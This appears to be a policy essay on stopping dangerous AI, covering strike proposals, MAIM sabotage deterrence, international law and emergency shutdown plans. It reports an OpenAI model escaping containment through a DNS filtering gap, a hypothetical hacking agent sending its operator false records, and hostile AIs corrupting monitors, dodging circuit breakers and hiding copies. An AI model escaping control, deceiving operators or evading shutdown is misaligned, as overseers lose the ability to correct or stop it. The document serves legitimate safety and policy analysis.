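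How much nuclear risk to accept depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose a strike carries a 5% risk of a war that kills 5 billion people, for an expected loss of 250 million lives. Let p be the chance that the project would otherwise kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and s the share of that danger the strike removes. The strike saves more lives than it costs if

p × s × 8 billion > 250 million

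so p × s has to be above about 3%. If the strike removes half the danger, it is worthwhile when p is above 6%. If the project can rebuild elsewhere and the strike removes only a tenth of the danger, p has to be above 31%. Yudkowsky puts p close to 100%, so he would accept the strike in both cases. Someone who puts p at 1% would reject even a strike that removed the danger completely. (The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever living, makes a strike easier to justify.)

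Most public argument has been about p. But s matters just as much, and s is low if bombing only delays a determined country by a few years.

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He has called it extraordinary but possible, whereas he thinks a ban is impossible if every country must agree to it voluntarily.

### What the draft treaty says about force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has put the idea into treaty language. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book and responds partly to members of Congress who had asked what concrete proposals would help. It is an illustration by people who say they are not experts in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer version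 for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that everyone should be included because, with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, whoever builds it.

The longer version bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring. These two limits fit together. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 16 of them would reach the ban's limit after

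10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. A secret cluster of 16,000 H100s would get there in less than two days. Inspectors who waited for proof of an illegal run would therefore be too late to stop it, and the coalition would have to act on the discovery of the cluster. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the limit leaves a wide safety margin. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would occupy the same 16,000 chips for five years, which leaves time for sanctions and inspections.

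Under MIRI's proposal, a member state could take "protective actions" against any country, including one that never signed, if there was credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence or was about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states would have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and say under what conditions it would stop. It could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. Other members would agree not to treat an attack that met these conditions as aggression.

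Abecassis, who coauthored the longer version, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent shared threat. The comparison is only partly apt, because an ordinary defensive alliance responds to a visible attack, while this one would respond to a construction project and a forecast of what it might produce.

The evidence would often be disputed. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The same chips can train a model for weather forecasting or for general reasoning. A state that wanted to weaken a rival could claim that an ordinary data center had to be destroyed for safety. The draft's ban on regime change and conquest limits what such a state could do next, but does not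 prevent it from making the false claim. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, although UN inspectors had been in the country until days before.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. It suggests other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. A cartel of the leading countries would be easier to establish than a worldwide ban, but separating uses would not help much if the danger came from losing control of a civilian system.

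Most treaties rely on sanctions, reputation or the threat that the other side will stop complying too, so supporters exaggerate when they reply that every serious treaty depends on force in the end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no clause that lets its members bomb a violator. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through years of sanctions. For most countries, one more nuclear state was better than a war in Korea. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, the world could not tolerate even one such failure, and a treaty enforced only by sanctions would be too weak.

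### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from rivalry between states and does not require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself, and argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

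A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The state would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish. A government that expects this reaction should see little point in racing to build superintelligence.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn how far the rival had got. It could then interfere covertly, for example by having an insider damage a training run. It would move next to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power stations that supply them, and only after that to physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary" because the quieter methods should be enough.

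That hope has some precedent. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. No war followed, but Iran replaced the machines fairly quickly and later installed many more.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in what triggers an attack. A nuclear state retaliates once an attack has clearly begun, with missiles in the air or already landed. Under MAIM, a state has to attack while its rival is still working, based on a judgment that the project is getting too close. Much of the progress might come from better software inside a single company, which would not change the buildings or power use that satellites can observe. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

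Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims. Roughly, they are that a state expects to lose its security if a rival gets superintelligence alone, that it is willing to use sabotage to prevent this, and that the rival will back down when threatened or attacked. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. It would be most dangerous if the third claim were false, because the rival would respond to sabotage with sabotage or missiles, starting a war.

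The belief that superintelligence would bring decisive military power gives governments a strong reason to build it quickly and an equally strong reason to stop their rivals from building it. Governments that doubt this have less reason to race or to risk a war over someone else's project.

Threats would probably also encourage secrecy. A developer that expected sabotage would screen its staff, hide its plans and move its chips underground. Outsiders would then know less about its progress and might attack on weaker evidence, and safety researchers outside the project would find it harder to check the system. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hardening a facility is slow and expensive, that rivals could act during construction, and that the finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers or a disloyal employee. This is convincing for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips,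 but it would be less so if better methods eventually let a small, hidden cluster do the same work.

To make MAIM more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation steps in advance, let others see more of what their projects are doing, and build large data centers away from cities. The first two measures would reduce mistakes by giving states better information. Remote data centers would mean fewer deaths in a strike, but leaders who expected few deaths might also order one more readily.

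### Strikes on Chinese data centers

In 2026 the idea appeared in mainstream American defense policy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI* examines how competition between the United States and China would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed.

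The executive summary, which never mentions bombing, makes nine recommendations. One is that officials run an exercise on what would justify American action against a Chinese AGI project and what form it could take. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

The body of the report more explicitly recommends that, if China makes a surprise breakthrough, the United States consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, possibly before the Chinese system is finished. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes saw one advantage in cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold and could lead to a general war.

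At an online event a week after publication, Stokes added that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Some press coverage mixed this remark with quotations from the report. In both the report and the remark, Stokes asked the government to study and prepare for strikes but did not recommend carrying one out.

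The Chinese news site Guancha nevertheless reported that an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centers. It called the idea extremely reckless and said that attacking civilian infrastructure over a hypothetical technology would turn a technological competition directly into a shooting war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, similarly said that striking data centers over what they might be used for later would be "the height of recklessness".

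In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, calls proposals to bomb data centers "irresponsible rhetoric" that is taking hold in capitals around the world. He expects the temptation to start a preemptive war to grow as more governments come to see AGI as a source of permanent advantage.

There is a good argument for planning, since a president who first considers the question in the middle of a crisis will decide badly, and an exercise might well persuade officials that bombing China would be a terrible idea. But the rest of the study weakens the case for ever bombing China. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength. It also finds that AGI is not the central goal of China's AI community, at least so far, and that AGI may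 arrive gradually and be hard to observe. If so, the United States may never be able to show that a strike has become necessary.

These strikes also differ from Yudkowsky's in purpose. Under his ban, the United States would give up the same technology it denied to others, and he wrote that China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage. A strike to stop China from getting AGI first would leave American companies free to build it. Even if American officials were worried about loss of control, Chinese leaders would have good reason to treat the safety argument as a pretext. That suspicion could damage the talks on safety measures that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to pursue.

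### What strikes on nuclear programs achieved

Yudkowsky has cited Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. Yudkowsky argues that without the attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2011 study that drew on Iraqi sources. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no organized program to do so. Afterward, Saddam Hussein started a secret program with far more money and staff, and Iraq tried to enrich uranium at sites that foreign intelligence largely missed. The strike removed one route to a bomb but seems to have made Iraq more determined to find another. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the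 program.

Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria is a better example for supporters. Syria did not retaliate and never rebuilt the site. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. Syria also depended on North Korean help that it could not easily replace.

The results in Iran are less clear. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American intelligence analysts initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could then no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

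That missing uranium is a useful comparison for AI. The buildings were large and easy to find, but the most valuable product could fit in a few vehicles. A model's weights are far easier to move, and unlike uranium they can be copied. But an AI project is vulnerable in a way Iran's program was not, because it needs huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers.

Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In 1964 the Johnson administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered striking them in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but did not attack. These precedents offer some support for attacking an early project in a weaker country, but almost none for bombing data centers in China or the United States.

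### When the law would allow a strike

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state can also invite foreign forces to act on its own territory.

The UN Security Council could treat a dangerous AI project as a threat to peace and authorize an attack on it. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI projects, would veto any strike on their own. The Council might approve a strike on a smaller country if all five wanted to stop its project.

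Without the Council's approval, the attacker would have to claim self-defense against an attack that had not happened yet. Many governments and lawyers accept such claims when the attack is imminent. The classic test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later falls far short of that standard.

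Some lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a threat counts as imminent if the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This suits AI better, since a strike may be useless once the model's weights have spread. But the test still assumes that somebody is preparing an attack. Neither a company that accidentally loses control of its model nor a government that wants AGI for economic growth has planned to attack anyone. The separate legal defense of necessity can excuse some breaches of international law in the face of grave danger, but not aggression.

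Israel claimed self-defense after its attack on Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2025, Israel and the United States both claimed self-defense for their strikes on Iran. The Council did not condemn those strikes, but an American veto would have blocked any resolution, so the lack of condemnation is weak evidence that the law has changed.

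MIRI relies on the right of self-defense and argues that states may have to act early because the danger could develop quickly. The draft treaty would help most among its members, who could consent in advance to inspections and perhaps to attacks on their own illegal data centers. It could not take away the rights of a country that never signed, and the UN Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it. Yudkowsky has conceded that striking a nonmember would be extraordinary.

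Threats raise a similar problem, because the Charter also forbids threatening force that would be illegal to use. A public threat to bomb any project that passed a certain threshold could break the law even if no attack followed. The legality of espionage is unsettled, but a cyberattack that caused fires or explosions would probably count as force. The lower steps of MAIM are therefore easier to defend legally than the higher ones.

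Even a state with a right to use force must choose its targets lawfully. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it uses much the same definition.

A data center that runs targeting software for an army can meet this test even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Engineers in the building count because they are normally still civilians. Hospital patients and others who would suffer when services they rely on failed also count, although lawyers disagree about how far down the chain of consequences an attacker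 has to look. If the attacker could disable only the part the military uses, for example by cutting power to one hall, it would have to consider doing that instead.

An attack on a company training a new model for civilian customers is much harder to justify. The law allows attacks on objects that a military intends to use later, so evidence that an army planned to use the finished model would help the attacker's case. But the attack must offer a definite military advantage, and a guess about what a half-trained model might eventually do doesn't meet that standard. The attacker must also warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. A warning would give data center staff time to leave, and they could take a copy of the weights with them.

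## Emergency plans for a system already out of control

Published emergency plans for an AI that has already escaped are almost entirely about gentler measures a government can try before it attacks anything. No government appears to have published a military plan for fighting a rogue AI, though classified plans may exist.

Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for stopping an AI in the United States. First, someone has to detect the problem. The developer or cloud company then disconnects the system and cancels its passwords, and the developer tries to shut down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator can switch off the building. The fifth step is to compel internet companies to cut off the building's internet access, and the sixth is to disconnect it from the power grid.

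None of these steps is military, which makes sense at home. If an operator in Virginia refused to turn off a data center, the government could send armed officers to escort engineers to the switch. But most of the steps need the cooperation of people at the site, so a government might run out of nonmilitary measures much sooner if the data center were in a foreign country that refused to help.

The early steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has corrupted the company's monitoring, or because people don't agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that it would not be a coincidence if all four failures happened at once, because a hostile AI would try to cause them all.

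### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and hostile systems call for different responses. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them is enough. The right tool is therefore a circuit breaker, an automatic cutoff that people install in advance and can quickly reset. US stock exchanges have one that halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

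A hostile AI could learn what triggers a circuit breaker and avoid triggering it, or wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher would therefore use deliberate escalation. Increasingly senior officials would approve increasingly severe measures, and would keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The table gives examples of each of the three classes of response.

| Class | Escalation against a hostile AI | Circuit breakers for an accident |
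|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, required human approval |
| 1: computing clusters and networks | Cutting off networks and compute, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up the national network |
| 2: power and production | Shutting down power stations and factories | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links between them |

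Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down two or three data centers would rarely be enough, because an AI that has left its first site has probably spread to many. A limited bombing campaign would therefore seldom be useful, and a government would need either one strike or measures on a national scale.

The framework doesn't discuss conventional bombing, and it mentions high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and nuclear weapons only in a footnote on Class 2. The same footnote suggests that if nobody can reach the people who control power and factories, a rule may be needed that shuts everything down without further orders. An AI would have difficulty blocking such a rule, but an ordinary communications failure could trigger it.

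Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because false alarms would do so much damage. A national cutoff that went off by mistake once in every 100,000 hours of operation would have about an 8% chance each year of blacking out the country needlessly. Gruetzemacher makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer carry out the shutdown themselves.

The framework leaves out detection, so it doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an attack in the first hour. A reasonable compromise is to let circuit breakers for single sites trip automatically but require people to investigate before resetting them. This delays the restart by a few hours after an accident, but it avoids giving a hostile AI a second chance.

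### When to lift the restrictions

Gruetzemacher wants the threat eliminated before restrictions end, because dormant copies could restart immediately afterward. After an accident, disabling whatever let the systems coordinate may be enough. But a hostile AI may hide or try to deceive the people searching for it.

But the shutdown does more damage the longer the search takes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy has survived, each week of searching halves that chance, and a second outbreak would do as much harm as 20 weeks of restrictions. The first week of searching lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, which avoids expected harm equal to 0.25 × 20 = 5 weeks of restrictions. The fourth week avoids only about 0.6 weeks' worth, less than the week of restrictions it adds. Under these assumptions, the government should stop after three weeks and accept a 6% chance that a copy remains.

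If a second outbreak would be as bad as 1,000 weeks of restrictions, the government should search for eight weeks, which leaves a 0.2% chance of one. So it isn't worth waiting for complete certainty in either case, but a country that ran out of food or medicine after ten days could not last even three weeks. Gruetzemacher concedes that recovery can begin while the AI is only contained, though it would be harder and more painful.

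### What other plans would prepare

RAND's plan, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the period before a crisis. It finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a company could notice something alarming and have no agreed point at which to call the government.

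They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments would track compute, consider making companies report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers would practice their emergency procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. None of these recommendations involves military force.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* is mainly about a planned halt to AI development, but an appendix covers emergencies. It proposes ways to find the machines a rogue AI is using, such as tracing its internet address. To slow the AI's spread, cloud companies, financial services and freelance job sites would check that their customers were real people. This would make it harder for the AI to rent computers, move money or hire someone. The checks would also hinder criminals, so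 they would be useful even if no AI ever escaped.

The appendix lists electromagnetic pulse weapons, partial grid shutdowns and cyber weapons as subjects for research on stopping an AI that has spread to personal computers. It is unclear whether any of them would work. The appendix doesn't propose bombing data centers. An AI confined to data centers is relatively easy to shut down, at least technically.

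*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is the nearest thing to a published defense strategy, but it addresses threats from rival states rather than from a rogue AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. These measures could help deter a hostile state, but data centers that can keep running through an attack would also be harder to stop if the AI inside them were out of control.

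### What companies can stop today

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got limited access to the internet. While working on a research question, it found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

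The people were also slow. OpenAI already had its 30-minute rule, which Fortune had reported in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but according to the published timeline, the September run continued for far longer than 30 minutes.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

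The company also built a central halt system that covers every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the halt system goes down. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that circuit breakers leave a system disconnected when they break.

Saving two and a half hours could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a 1.5-terabyte model took about 200 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A delay as long as September's, up to 168 minutes in all, would have let 84% of the file out. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and it had taken 35 seconds, the figure would have been about 9%. (The real gap was probably much too narrow for a file that size.)

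The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act, so most of the remaining delay is in noticing the problem and deciding whether to respond. The system also covers only OpenAI's own research machines, so it could not stop a copy running on someone else's machines.

### Who can order a shutdown

If a company will not or cannot stop its AI, the US government has no quick legal way to do it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and the realistic route is through the courts. After the president declares a grid emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to utilities, but that authority exists to keep the grid working. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or under threat of war, but nobody has tested it on a data center. These legal problems matter most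 in a smaller emergency, because officials might well ignore them in one that threatened civilization.

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false records, so nothing looks wrong. The model's original developer cannot turn the agent off because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware.

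A bill in Congress would fill part of the gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee at the end of November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

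The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and an operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. The mid-sized company in the example would probably fall below the second limit. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. That break-in began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

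Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. An AI that doubled its number of sites every day would grow from one site to more than 32,000 in that time. The department could act sooner if it heard about the problem some other way, but an emergency plan needs a deadline in hours. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

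Britain is considering a more direct power to shut down data centers. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel told Parliament that the country could not "pull the plug" if an AI took over its data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Even if the amendment passed, the government would still have to write those regulations.

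ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the bill was still at the committee stage there in late August. Ministers could also try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency regulations and order the destruction of property, though they have never used it against a data center.

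Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. That might stop a company from offering a dangerous model, but it would not turn off an escaped copy. The Act does not let the Commission cut a data center's electricity, although national governments may have emergency laws that go further.

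### Living through a drastic shutdown

Leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if their country can survive it. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest preparation to start with, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. No state has acted on that research, Gruetzemacher writes, though some hold food reserves for other reasons. Finland, for example, stores at least six months' supply of grain.

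Besides stored grain, a prepared country would need generators at mills and fuel pumps, which run on electricity. It would also need enough cash or ration cards to go around, because shops that take only card payments cannot sell anything without a network. Households can cover the first days themselves, and Sweden advises people to keep a week's supplies at home.

Water is harder to store. At four liters each, 340 million Americans would need almost 1.4 billion liters a day for drinking and basic cooking alone, enough to fill nearly 37,000 tanker trucks. No government could deliver that much by road every day, so water pumps would have to keep running during a blackout. Cutting power only to data centers would be much safer than blacking out whole regions, and grid companies could prepare by putting the largest sites on separate lines.

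Some patients would be in danger within days. More than half a million Americans depend on dialysis, usually three times a week, and each session takes electricity and over 100 liters of purified water. Under American standards, hospitals should plan for 96 hours without outside support, but they do not necessarily hold four days of fuel. Gruetzemacher also mentions the supply of medicines and, in cold countries, natural gas in winter. Nuclear reactors need cooling even when the grid is off, and American nuclear power stations keep about a week's diesel for this.

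Power can return quickly after a shutdown if the equipment is intact. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity on April 28, 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning because the equipment was mostly undamaged. This is a strong reason to cut a rogue AI's power with switches rather than weapons when either would achieve the same shutdown.

The switches have to work when software cannot be trusted. Gruetzemacher suggests that every large power system keep a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass through a computer, and that restarting it require two people to prove their identity in person. Robots would need regular permission from a system under human control to keep working. But if the shutdown also cut off that system, robots that delivered food or medicine would stop too.

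People would need other ways to communicate. The US government supports 77 radio stations with their own generators and fuel, which can reach more than 90% of Americans. These are good for telling the public what to do, but officials would also need to send orders to power stations and get replies, which they could do by shortwave radio. Since an AI can imitate voices, recipients would need other proof that an order was real, such as codes printed on paper and distributed beforehand.

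### Warning other states first

Stopping an AI that had spread abroad would require several governments to act together. Gruetzemacher proposes agreements, negotiated in advance, to shut down systems in several countries at once and cut the connections between them, but acknowledges that the framework does not specify how countries would cooperate. Cooperation would be difficult even among friendly countries. If ten countries each independently had a 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35%.

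Nuclear agreements offer some models for warning other countries about an escaped AI. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. An AI version would require a government to admit that a system on its territory had escaped, and governments are reluctant to make such admissions. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Later that year, countries agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.

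A state could give a false warning to get its rivals to turn off their data centers. As a safeguard, the state giving the warning could shut down its own first, where satellites or foreign inspectors can check. This would be expensive, so a state would be less likely to do it as a trick. It would also reassure others that the state was not trying to get ahead.

If a government decided to use missiles, it would need to tell other nuclear states what it was launching and where. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and planned impact areas. A government responding to a rogue AI might not be able to wait 24 hours. The Norwegian rocket scare of 1995 also showed that a warning is useless if it does not reach the radar crews. Governments would have to set up a faster channel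 and practice using it.

The most useful agreement might be with the countries that host the data centers. A host government could promise to cut the power itself and let foreign engineers confirm that it is off. It could also say in advance how it would ask for a strike if it lost control of the site. A strike at the host's request would not violate its sovereignty, and other states would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.
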